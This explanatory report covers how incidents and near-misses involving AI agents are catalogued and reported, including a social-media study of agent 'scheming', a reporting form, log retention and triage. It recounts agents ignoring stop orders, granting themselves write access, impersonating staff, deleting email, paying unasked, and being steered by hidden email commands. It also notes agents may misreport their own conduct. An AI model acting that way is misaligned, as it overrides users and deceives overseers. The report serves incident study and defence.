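Two collections with roots in security research accept first-hand accounts that have had no press coverage. One is AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit catalogue of weaknesses in particular models, datasets and systems. Anyone can propose an entry, and its editors look for evidence of the failure, such as prompts and outputs or test results. The builder in case D could submit the trace, but one failed payment is weak evidence that the model generally tends to pay bills unasked.

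MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, opened its AI Incident Sharing scheme in 2024. Contributors describe an event in a web form, and MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a community of members, not the public. The scheme is mainly for organisations that want to warn one another about attacks on AI systems. A builder can send a report but may never see anyone else's, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many reports there are.

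Some newer catalogues cover only agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 events in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and for deception. Twenty-five involve both. The security vendor Enkrypt AI runs the *Agent Incident Registry*, which invites submissions from anyone who has seen an agent "cause a real problem". Its staff set aside any report they cannot confirm from a source they can fetch. This rule is sensible for a public list, but it excludes someone whose only evidence is a log file full of private email.

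### How the cases got in, and how long it took

Cases A, B and C are all in the AI Incident Database, and each began with a person's own public account. Yue posted on X, and Bird and Shambaugh wrote articles. Case A is Incident 1542, with one report attached, and case B is Incident 1642, with two.

The page that lists them gives the date of each event but not of each entry, so the delay has to be estimated from the numbering. Incident 1368, on malicious OpenClaw skills, has a date of February 1, 2026, and Incident 1697 was on the front page around September 19, which is 230 days later. If the editors worked at a steady pace between those dates, they reached case A after

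230 × (1542 − 1368) ÷ (1697 − 1368) ≈ 122 days,

or in early June. The same sum puts case B in mid-August. Both would then have taken a little over three months from the event. This is only a rough guide, because the editors may well add incidents in batches. But if they entered Incident 1368 later than February 1, which is likely, the same method gives an even longer delay for the other two.

The OECD's software is much quicker once a newspaper has the story. For a builder, the wait for a newspaper may be endless.

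Case D would probably not get into any of these catalogues in a form that helped other people. The OECD's software would find no article, and AIAAIC's form requires links. The AI Incident Database's definition covers the event, but its editors would need a document as evidence. The builder could publish an account and submit a link to it, but would have to either put the details of a household's bills and payment service online or remove so much that an editor would have little reason to believe the harm was close.

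### What the press leaves out

Case A was newsworthy because the victim was in charge of alignment at Meta and had to run to stop her own agent. If a bookkeeper had lost the same emails in the same way, other owners could have learned the same lesson, but probably nobody would have published the story. Another OpenClaw event in the OECD's monitor has a similar appeal. The agent created dating profiles for its users, sometimes without their knowledge, and in at least one case used a real person's photos. The monitor's software classed this as an incident because it violated that person's rights (OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*).

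In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that databases built on news favour events that are novel or emotive, have a human story or cause measurable harm such as a death. Technical failures that hurt nobody are less likely to be included. The AI Incident Database had captured "only a small fraction" of the agent misbehaviour they collected (described below), which supports their argument. The comparison is a little harsh on the database, because many of their incidents rest on one person's screenshot, which a careful editor might reject.

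The OECD accepts much of the criticism. According to OECD's *AI Incidents*, it uses the press as a starting point because many incidents are never disclosed publicly, and it expects media and academic reports to cover only a small subset. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage relative to others, some lose it, and some come and go. A fall in reports about one kind of failure may therefore mean only that press interest has declined.

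All this makes the databases a poor guide to how often near-misses happen, but they are still useful. They already exist, are free to read, and cost little to run compared with a staffed service like ASRS. Unlike a company's inbox, they cover every maker's products. Other researchers can also build on them. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity of harm, and shows patterns such as the prevalence of system safety problems, as well as where reports are incomplete. A numbered entry gives people a stable way to refer to an event, much as a CVE identifier does for a vulnerability.

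Turri and Dzombak (2022) thought it was an advantage that no government runs these databases, because this encourages people with different perspectives to contribute. They also thought that government oversight could lead to a better coordinated response. To get more first-hand accounts, they suggested letting people submit them anonymously and pointed to ASRS as a model. Anonymity would help a builder who fears embarrassment, but it would not solve the evidence problem in case D unless the editors could also examine the trace in private.

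### What people post on X

The largest collection of first-hand accounts comes from social media. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, compiled it in a study funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly disobeying an instruction. Together, these include much of what this report calls near-misses.

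The study searched X for posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI and contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock. Posts also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the aim was to find transcripts rather than opinions. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. For a score of 5, the evidence had to be clear and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one.

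| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the first model's screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

About one post in 3,800 reached the third stage. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one (case C) scored 8, and none scored 9.

Many of the others resemble near-misses that a builder might have. One agent that was supposed to retrieve a verification code ignored repeated orders to stop and used its owner's email address to sign up for a new mail service. A coding agent in read-only mode noted the restriction in its reasoning and then gave itself permission to write a file. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, partly because agents mainly work with code and data that have backups. In one of the exceptions, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about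 $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

The researchers took several steps to check for errors. Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and nine language models scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreements count more the further apart the two scores are. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the best of the nine. It was prompted to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume a mundane error.

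This shows that the model ranks posts roughly as the experts do, but not that the events happened. A faked screenshot can fool an expert as easily as a model, and 52 hand-picked posts are a small basis for judging how many of the 895 belong there. Some of the posts were about Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was rating accounts of its own conduct. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic and that misunderstanding an instruction can look much like disobedience.

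Removing duplicates was also difficult. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude Opus 4.6, which they list as a tool under "manual review". They sensibly separated six different users' stories of Claude deleting data. But they also counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, although by their own descriptions one was a round-up and two were later reports of events already in the group. The true total is probably a little below 698, unless incidents wrongly merged in other groups offset the overcount.

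Social media also gives more weight to famous cases. Case A accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, spread over 17 days, while the next most popular incident had 11 posts. Counting incidents rather than posts corrects for most of this, but a builder with few followers may still go unnoticed. The researchers expect heavy under-reporting, because many users post nothing, employees often cannot share transcripts, and less technical people may not realise that anything unusual has happened.

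The project now called the Loss of Control Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, which ended on March 12. That is a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. Agents may have been behaving worse, people may have started posting better evidence, or more people may have been using agents, as OpenClaw had become popular in the meantime. Later figures suggest that the growth was not steady. The project counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). If the method stayed the same, June had about half as many incidents as the month to March 12, and July returned to roughly that earlier level.

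The number of entries in a news-based database can also be a poor measure of the number of incidents. When newspapers reported the study's findings, the monitor's software logged all of the nearly 700 cases as one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

### Organisations that report on themselves

In November 2026, two small organisations, the AI testing company Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI, published unusually frank accounts of incidents involving AI agents. Trajectory Labs had been running agents that went looking for answers on Epoch AI's live website. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which the agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data, so this was largely a near-miss.

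Neely (2026) points out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator required either account. He writes that Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

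Neely thinks both sides stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. That seems right, but builders are rarely in that situation. Case C is the only one of the four where they were, since the operator and Shambaugh both gave their versions and readers could compare them. In case D, nobody else knows that anything happened. Neely also concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. An evaluation company can gain clients by being open about a mistake, but when a hobbyist does the same, the main result is that strangers judge their competence.

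Organisations can also report the total number of runs, which posts on X leave out. The UK AISI published an account of 122 test runs it conducted. In 10 of them, an agent took actions beyond the scope of the test. It found 19 such actions, mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Because it reported the total, readers can see that the great majority of runs stayed within scope. A builder can give other owners similar information by adding one sentence, such as "this happened once in about 200 nights".

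People who encounter someone else's agent also have an outlet. Transluce, a research organisation, publishes reports of notable agent activity on the public internet, partly through a blog written by volunteers. An October 2026 post in its *Incident Investigations* describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers through a web-scanning service. The model and operator are unknown. Shambaugh was in a similar position when he first wrote about MJ Rathbun.

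### What a public post achieves, and what it costs

Posting is quick. Six posts about case C appeared on X within three days, while the database entries for cases A and B probably took months. A post requires no form or proof that the event was a vulnerability, and other owners may reply that they have seen the same thing. Posting can also prompt a company to act. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a failure at Replit that users first reported on X and that forced the company to update its agent. Under current CVE rules, making a flaw public can also strengthen the reporter's position if a supplier refuses to act.

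An issue on GitHub reaches the people who can change the software, and a blog has room for a full account. X and Reddit reach other users faster, but a screenshot posted there usually shows only a few lines of the run. A link to a shared chat is better evidence because the poster cannot doctor it, but it covers only conversations on the AI maker's own site. There is no such link for an agent running at home on an open-weight model, so readers have to trust the owner's screenshot or log file.

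Publication can also help attackers. A post describing an unfixed weakness exposes everyone running the same software until a patch arrives. Bird's agent could cancel any member's gym booking, and publishing the technical details before the repair would have let readers do the same. Secrecy matters less for a hidden command that attackers are already sending, as may have happened in case D. A warning can also describe the email without reproducing the command.

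Screenshots often contain other people's information. An inbox shows names and messages from people who never agreed to appear in a discussion of AI, and a payment page may show an account number. The poster can delete the image later, but others may already have copied it.

Posting about a near-miss usually hurts the poster's reputation. Readers questioned Bird's motives, and Yue's "rookie mistake" made international news. The AI Incident Database lists both as "deployers" of the agents, and lists the person who lost a place in the queue as "Gym member removed from waitlist by Andrew Bird's AI agent". An amateur who honestly reports a near-miss could find the same label attached to their name in search results years later, after the jokes have stopped.

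Researchers who collect such posts cannot fully prevent this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before reviewing posts, but their paper includes a permanent link to each example, so readers can see who wrote it if the post is still online. They reasoned that the posters had chosen to share these events publicly. That is fair, but someone who complained about an agent may not have expected to appear in a study of scheming.

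A builder can avoid most of these drawbacks by posting under a false name, as the operator in case C did. But readers then have little reason to believe the report, and an investigator who needs the full trace may have no way to ask for it.

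## What a report from an amateur builder should contain

Recipients want enough detail to find the cause, while reporters want to finish quickly. Longpre and colleagues ran into this conflict when designing FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form that connects to CERT/CC's platform. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers warned that long forms with many compulsory questions would discourage reporting. AI companies asked for more detail, including the reporter's country, a way to identify the session, and whether the reporter had used the API, a test page or another company's product.

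The paper gives no figure for how many reporters give up at each question. If 2 percent of the people still filling in a form gave up at each question, a form with 7 questions would keep 0.98⁷ ≈ 87 percent of those who started it, and a form with 53 would keep 0.98⁵³ ≈ 34 percent. Hobbyists whose agents did no harm probably give up at a higher rate than researchers who hope for a bounty.

### Twelve forms compared

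Longpre and colleagues chose twelve prominent reporting systems run or proposed by AI companies, incident databases and security organisations. They recorded what each accepts, how many fields it has, and whether it allows anonymity, sharing and publication. They also checked which of 29 kinds of information each form requests, such as the system's version, the steps to reproduce a flaw, and whom it harmed.

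| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| OECD (proposed) | 7 | 29 | No |
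| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI, for comparison | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The researchers looked at most of these forms in the second half of 2025, so some details may be out of date. For example, Anthropic has since closed its older disclosure programme.

A shorter form can collect more kinds of information than a longer one. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the 29 kinds of information, while FLARE-AI's has at most 30 fields and covers 22. Of the twelve systems, only three allow anonymous reports, nine let reporters make an issue public, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

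The survey and the consultations revealed five design problems:

- Reporters do not know that the forms exist. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Hobbyists presumably know less.
- It is hard to tell what each form accepts, and the forms classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways.
- Forms leave out facts that recipients need. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.
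- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a reporter has to notify every affected company separately.
- Few forms give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse. A reporter who attaches it as evidence may be committing a crime.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident in any AI system. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

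1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the site blocks the ordinary submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The form then shows only the questions that apply, so a reporter who sees no possible misuse doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

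The builder in case D would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, even without suspecting an attack, because if an ordinary bill can make the agent pay, a fraudster could do the same with a fake one.

However, near-misses have no category of their own. A builder whose agent actually submitted a payment and a researcher who suspects that an agent might would both answer that no harm has occurred. Adding a question such as "Did this actually happen, and if so, what stopped it?" would distinguish the two cases.

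The six compulsory fields are a reporter identifier, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Although the identifier is listed as compulsory, the paper says elsewhere that contact details are optional. Reporters can also give steps to reproduce the flaw, attach files, and say whether they plan to publish.

Some of the changes Longpre and colleagues made after the consultations should help amateurs. An early version of the form forced reporters to choose which model was involved, but they can now answer that they do not know. The form also explains technical terms. It now asks about "potential policy violations" because the original label, "policy violations", sounded like an admission of wrongdoing. A builder who wrote the agent's instructions could easily have read it that way.

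FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each fact so that software can read it. A recipient can convert the file to its own format, and the site uses the same labels to suggest recipients. If a report names a model, for instance, the site lists the model's developer along with suitable coordinators and databases. The reporter can choose among them or download the file without sending it.

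The site does not store reports centrally, so attackers have no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal. But if ten builders report the same kind of unrequested payment to ten different places, the pattern may go unnoticed. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had earlier proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to help route reports. FLARE-AI automates the routing, but people at CERT/CC or another recipient still have to compare the reports.

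When the site opened in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The developers do not seem to have announced wider delivery since, so a builder should download the file and send it directly to whoever maintains the agent software or the model.

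When the paper appeared, nobody had measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, and Longpre and colleagues left that to future work. In their user tests, security researchers reported flaws they had already found, so the tests show little about how the form works for someone at home who has never reported anything.

An easier form may also attract many trivial reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, raises this concern in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), though she thinks FLARE-AI could be useful. A bill introduced in Congress in June would require NIST to develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database of them (Knight, 2026).

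### What an agent report needs beyond this

FLARE-AI is for all AI systems, and the fields the paper lists do not include an agent's permissions, tools or standing instructions. Builders can put these in the description, but only if they know these details matter.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would look for. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to the conditions that led to it, and they divide the causes of agent failures into three groups:

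- System factors are present before the run starts. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing prompt and the agent software.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

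In case D, software that submits payments without approval is a system factor. The saved login is a contextual factor, and so is a hidden command, if there was one. If the agent mistook an ordinary bill for an order to pay, it made an error of understanding. These have different remedies. The maintainers can add an approval step, the builder can log out, and the model's maker can train the next version to tell a bill from an instruction.

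Amateurs do not have to do this analysis themselves, but whoever does it needs the facts. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from the public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. They wanted the logs and the model's written reasoning, which were not public.

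They address their advice on keeping records to developers and to deployers, meaning whoever puts an agent into use. At home the deployer is the builder, who has some of the necessary information but may not have kept it:

| What to report | Why it matters | What a home builder usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Shows what the model read and did | All of it if the software saved it; otherwise perhaps only the chat |
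| Model and version | Lets others run the same task | The file for an open-weight model; for an API model, sometimes only a general name |
| Quantisation or fine-tuning | Either can change behaviour | Their own changes, but not always the uploader's |
| Agent software version | Tells maintainers which code to examine | The current version, which may be newer |
| Permissions | Show what damage was possible | The current settings |
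| Tools and add-ons | May be faulty or contain hidden commands | Names, but seldom versions |
| Instructions | Show whether the agent disobeyed | The request; the standing files may have changed since |
| What stopped the event | Separates a safeguard from luck | Often the only person who knows |
| What could have followed | Helps recipients judge severity | A rough estimate |

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 15 at 4 bits, so many people run the smaller copy at home. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. People publish many altered copies under similar names, so the most reliable way to identify an open-weight model is by its hash. This is a short code that a standard program calculates from the file, and two people who get the same code have the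 same file.

Some proposed reports would require too much from amateurs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed standard components for mandatory reports and wants them to inform reports from citizens too. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these components include model cards and datasheets, in which developers document a model and its training data. A builder could at most link to these documents.

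Sidhu and colleagues offer a more practical rule. The first report should request only what a reporter can reasonably provide, and follow-up reports can add technical detail. They also advise reporters to mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown, and to describe what the system did without explaining why. This last piece of advice is particularly useful for agents, because a trace can show that the agent submitted a payment form, but a reporter who writes "it thought I wanted the bill paid" is guessing.

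### Saving the facts by default

The agent software could save most of the facts in the table automatically, because they are on the computer during the run. At the start of each run, it could record the versions, permissions and tools, copy the standing instructions, and calculate the model's hash. At every step, it could save the exact text it sends to the model, the model's reply and any tool result.

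The exact text matters because it can differ from what the owner sees. In case A, it would show whether the summary dropped Yue's instruction to wait, and whether any instructions to be proactive were still in the agent's files. In case C, it would show which company's model wrote each part of the blog post.

Storing these logs would cost little. If an agent calls the model 200 times a night and sends 200 kilobytes of text each time, its log grows by 40 megabytes a night, or 1.2 gigabytes a month. Much of that text repeats from one call to the next, so compression would shrink the log considerably.

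Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents can make purchases or help with financial decisions. They note that Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. A builder who wants the maker of an API model to examine its own copy of the prompts and outputs should therefore report within a few weeks.

Agent software could delete old logs on a similar schedule but keep any run in which the owner pressed stop or refused a request. It should also keep runs in which a payment, deletion or outgoing message failed, because the first rule would miss case D, where the builder was asleep.

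Companies that join SAFE, a proposed scheme for sharing lessons from AI security incidents, may soon have to keep such records. *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations wants participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. Hobbyists will not be members, so the default settings matter more for them.

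The agent should not be able to change the log. OpenClaw's agents can edit their own standing instructions, and they could alter a log in the same folder just as easily. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing records so that unauthorised changes are detectable. The log should stay on the owner's computer, preferably encrypted, until the owner decides to share it and has removed personal data.

### A complete report for case D

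The details below are invented, like the case itself. The right-hand column uses the three labels that Sidhu and colleagues recommend.

| Field | Builder's answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | My agent submitted an online payment that I had not asked for. The payment failed. | Known |
| When | 2:14 am on November 14, 2026. I noticed at 7:30 am. | Known |
| Harm so far | None. I checked my account and no money had left it. | Known |
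| Could someone misuse this? | Yes, perhaps by sending a false bill. | Estimated |
| Model | Open-weight, 30 billion parameters, running on my computer. I attach the file name and hash. | Known |
| Changes to the model | It is a 4-bit copy. I did no fine-tuning. | Known |
| Other changes by the uploader | I can't tell. | Unknown |
| Agent software | Version 1.8.2, with one add-on for reading PDFs. | Known |
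| Tools and permissions | It could read my email and a folder of bills, and use a browser with a saved login to my payment service. It could submit forms without asking me. | Known |
| Was that the default setting? | I don't remember changing it. | Unknown |
| Instructions | "Sort this month's bills and list what is due." My standing instructions do not mention payments. | Known |
| What the agent did | It read 11 emails, opened the payment page, entered a payee and $184.60, and submitted the form. It got a sign-in page, recorded an error and went back to sorting. | Known |
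| What I expected | It would list the bill and leave the payment to me. | Known |
| What stopped it | My login had expired. The software gave no warning and did not ask for approval. | Known |
| What could have followed | I could have lost $184.60, and more on later nights. The payee's name matches one of my bills, but I don't know whose account number it is. | Estimated |
| Cause | The model may have misread a bill, or an email may have contained a hidden command. | Unknown |
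| How often | Once in about 40 nights. I have not tried to repeat it. | Estimated |
| What I did next | I deleted the saved login and turned the agent off. I kept the model file, the trace and the original emails. | Known |
| Who else knows | Nobody. I have not posted about it. | Known |
| Evidence | I attach the trace, without names or account numbers. An analyst can ask me for the emails. | Known |
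| Contact | An email address that does not include my name. | Known |

If the software filled in the technical rows, the builder could probably finish the rest in fifteen minutes.

The "unknown" answers help the recipient decide what to check. A maintainer can install a fresh copy of version 1.8.2 and see whether it submits forms without approval. If it does, the builder can argue that the default is insecure, which could matter for a CVE. An analyst can search the original emails for a hidden command. A screenshot would not be enough, because an attacker can write the command in white text on a white background, which the model reads but a person does not see.

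The line about frequency helps recipients interpret a failed attempt to reproduce the event. If the agent does this once in 40 runs, there is about a 60 percent chance that it won't happen in 20 repeat runs (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). Anyone who repeats the test should use a dummy payment page.

This report should go first to the maintainers of the agent software, because an approval step would help no matter which explanation is right. If an analyst finds a hidden command, CERT/CC should hear about it too, since the same email may work on other agents.

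### Should the agent write the report?

An agent could complete most of this form in seconds, and some builders would never report without one. It can look up version numbers, find the relevant part of a long trace and put the account into the technical format that maintainers expect. In case B, Bird had his agent report the vulnerability.

An agent may describe its own conduct wrongly. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, citing a 2023 paper by Turpin and others. They also cite Baker and others, who found that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide it.

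An agent may also lack the evidence. After the compaction in case A, the agent could have reported that nobody had told it to wait, because the text it still had contained no such instruction. If a hidden command in an email caused the payment in case D, that command may still be in the conversation when the agent drafts the report, and it could include an instruction not to mention the email.

Small wording errors can also mislead. An agent might write that "a safeguard blocked the payment" when the payment failed only because a login had expired. A tired builder could easily approve that sentence, and the recipient would then treat the event as less urgent.

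It would be safer to copy the versions, settings, times and tool calls from the log with ordinary code than with a model. The builder should write what they asked for, what stopped the event and what could have followed. A model can then draft a summary that cites a line of the trace for every statement, so that the builder can check it. Preferably, a different model should do this in a new session without tools. A hidden command in the trace might still distort the summary, but it could not make that model send or delete anything.

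The builder should also say which parts of the report a model wrote. Maintainers are already wary of machine-written reports, and they could lose trust in an honest reporter who doesn't disclose that a model drafted theirs.

The agent should not send the report itself. The recipient may not realise that it came from an AI, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. An agent that can report its own failures to outsiders without approval could also send them private documents, such as the household's bills.

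## Sorting reports, ranking them and getting something fixed

Even a complete report needs someone to read it, decide how much it matters and find a person who can act on it. An analyst could triage it in this order: look for urgent danger, check that the report is genuine, compare it with earlier reports, rank it, choose a recipient and reply. Urgent danger comes first because an agent that tried to pay a stranger may soon try again.

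### Urgent danger, authenticity and duplicates

An analyst should read the start of every report on the day it arrives to check whether the same thing could hurt anyone while the report waits in the queue. It could if the agent is still running with the same permissions, or if an attacker may be sending the same hidden command to other people. In either case, the analyst should warn whoever can stop the danger and tell the builder to disconnect the agent before checking anything else. In case C, the agent kept running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh.

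Analysts should judge urgency from facts like these and ignore the reporter's severity rating. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer program curl, writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a security researcher to understate a problem. An amateur could easily understate one, for instance by assuming that a safeguard stopped the agent when an expired login did.

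An analyst can test a report's authenticity by looking for false claims. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk by Stenberg (2026), examines a fabricated report in which the faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was made up and the crash never happened. For a report about an agent, the analyst can check whether the tools named in the trace exist in that software version, whether the timestamps are in order and whether the model's hash matches a known file. A sensible rule is to reject a report only when something in it is false, and to ask the builder about anything missing. A careful forger will sometimes get through, but a stricter rule would mostly exclude honest people who didn't save their logs.

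The channel could handle duplicate reports by keeping one record per fault and listing every separate event under it. Security teams regard duplicates as wasted work, and Stenberg attributed them in his talk to several people running the same tools. For near-misses, though, a second independent report is the best evidence that the first event was not a fluke. The main risk is merging reports that only look alike. If one agent deletes mail because a summary dropped an instruction and another does so because of a hidden command, a merged record could hide an attack. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many, so the channel could record both numbers.

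### Ranking events that did no harm

Ranking near-misses by actual harm would put nearly all of them at zero, so an analyst has to estimate how bad the event could have been, how often it will recur and how many people are exposed to it.

The worst outcome considered needs a limit, because almost any agent with a browser could in theory cause a disaster. The analyst can imagine the event without the one thing that stopped it, such as the expired login in case D, and ask what would plausibly have followed for this builder or someone with a similar set-up.

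These quantities vary enormously, so a simple scheme could give one point for each tenfold increase:

| Points | Plausible worst loss | Recurrence in one set-up | Set-ups exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | Once in 10,000 months | 1 |
| 1 | $100 | Once in 1,000 months | 10 |
| 2 | $1,000 | Once in 100 months | 100 |
| 3 | $10,000 | Once in 10 months | 1,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 or more, or a serious injury | Monthly or more often | 10,000 or more |

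Adding the points has the same effect as multiplying the quantities, so the expected loss is roughly 10^(total − 3) dollars a month. Here is how the four cases might score, with cases B and D split by cause:

| Report | Loss | Recurrence | Exposed | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, if an email held a hidden command | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | An attacker can send it to many people and choose the amount |
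| A, the lost instruction | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Any long conversation can trigger a summary |
| B, the agent's conduct | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Many people use the model, some with more important systems than a gym's |
| C, the blog post | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Severe for the target, but few operators write such instructions |
| D, if the model misread a bill | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Frequent, but only where the agent can pay without asking |
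| B, the booking software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Easy to exploit, but the loss is a few gym classes |

These scores are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a one-point gap means little. The builder in case D saw one event in about 40 nights, which would earn 4 points for recurrence. The table gives it 3 because builders whose agents ran for 40 nights without an event don't send reports, so the rate across all builders is probably lower.

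Security scores would rank these reports very differently. The booking software report, ranked last here, is the only one that clearly describes a vulnerability, so it is the only one sure to get a CVSS score. The CVSS formula has no term for how many people use the product or how often it fails without an attacker.

The curl project does not use CVSS either. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), it assigns one of four severity levels and often looks back at how it judged recent cases. A near-miss channel could keep its past rankings to compare new reports against. Stenberg also complains that AI tools now find strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A builder's report has an advantage here because the event has already happened at least once in ordinary use.

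A low rank should not delay a cheap repair. The analyst can forward the booking flaw in ten minutes.

### How many reruns it takes to see the behaviour again

Most faults in ordinary software appear every time someone repeats the right steps, but an agent that misbehaved once may behave well on the next run. An analyst who closes a report as "not reproducible" after three tries has therefore learned very little about the fault.

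If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a chance c of seeing it, the analyst therefore needs at least

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
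| 1 in 40 (case D) | 28 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

If each run in case D takes five minutes, 119 runs take about ten hours, so a computer can do them overnight with a dummy payment page. After a repair, the maintainers need about as many runs without the behaviour before they can be fairly confident that the repair worked. Twenty such runs would rule out, at the same 95 percent level, only a rate above about 14 percent.

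The formula assumes that every rerun has the same chance of failure as the original run. A different inbox or a newer model version could reduce that chance to zero, and then no number of reruns will reproduce the failure.

With a full trace, an analyst can look for the cause without repeating most of the run. They give the model the exact text it had just before it opened the payment page and sample its next reply 100 times. Suppose it tries to open the page in 30 of those replies. The analyst then samples another 100 replies with each of the 11 emails removed in turn. That makes 1,200 replies, which take a little over three hours at ten seconds each. If the rate falls from 30 percent to almost zero when one email is missing, that email is the trigger. A person still has to read it to see whether it contains a hidden command or is an ordinary bill.

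A channel should therefore record "not seen in 50 runs" and keep the report open to new evidence, especially if a similar one arrives.

### What machine-written reports did to curl

A new channel also has to expect carelessly written reports. Curl's experience with them is well documented because Stenberg writes about it often.

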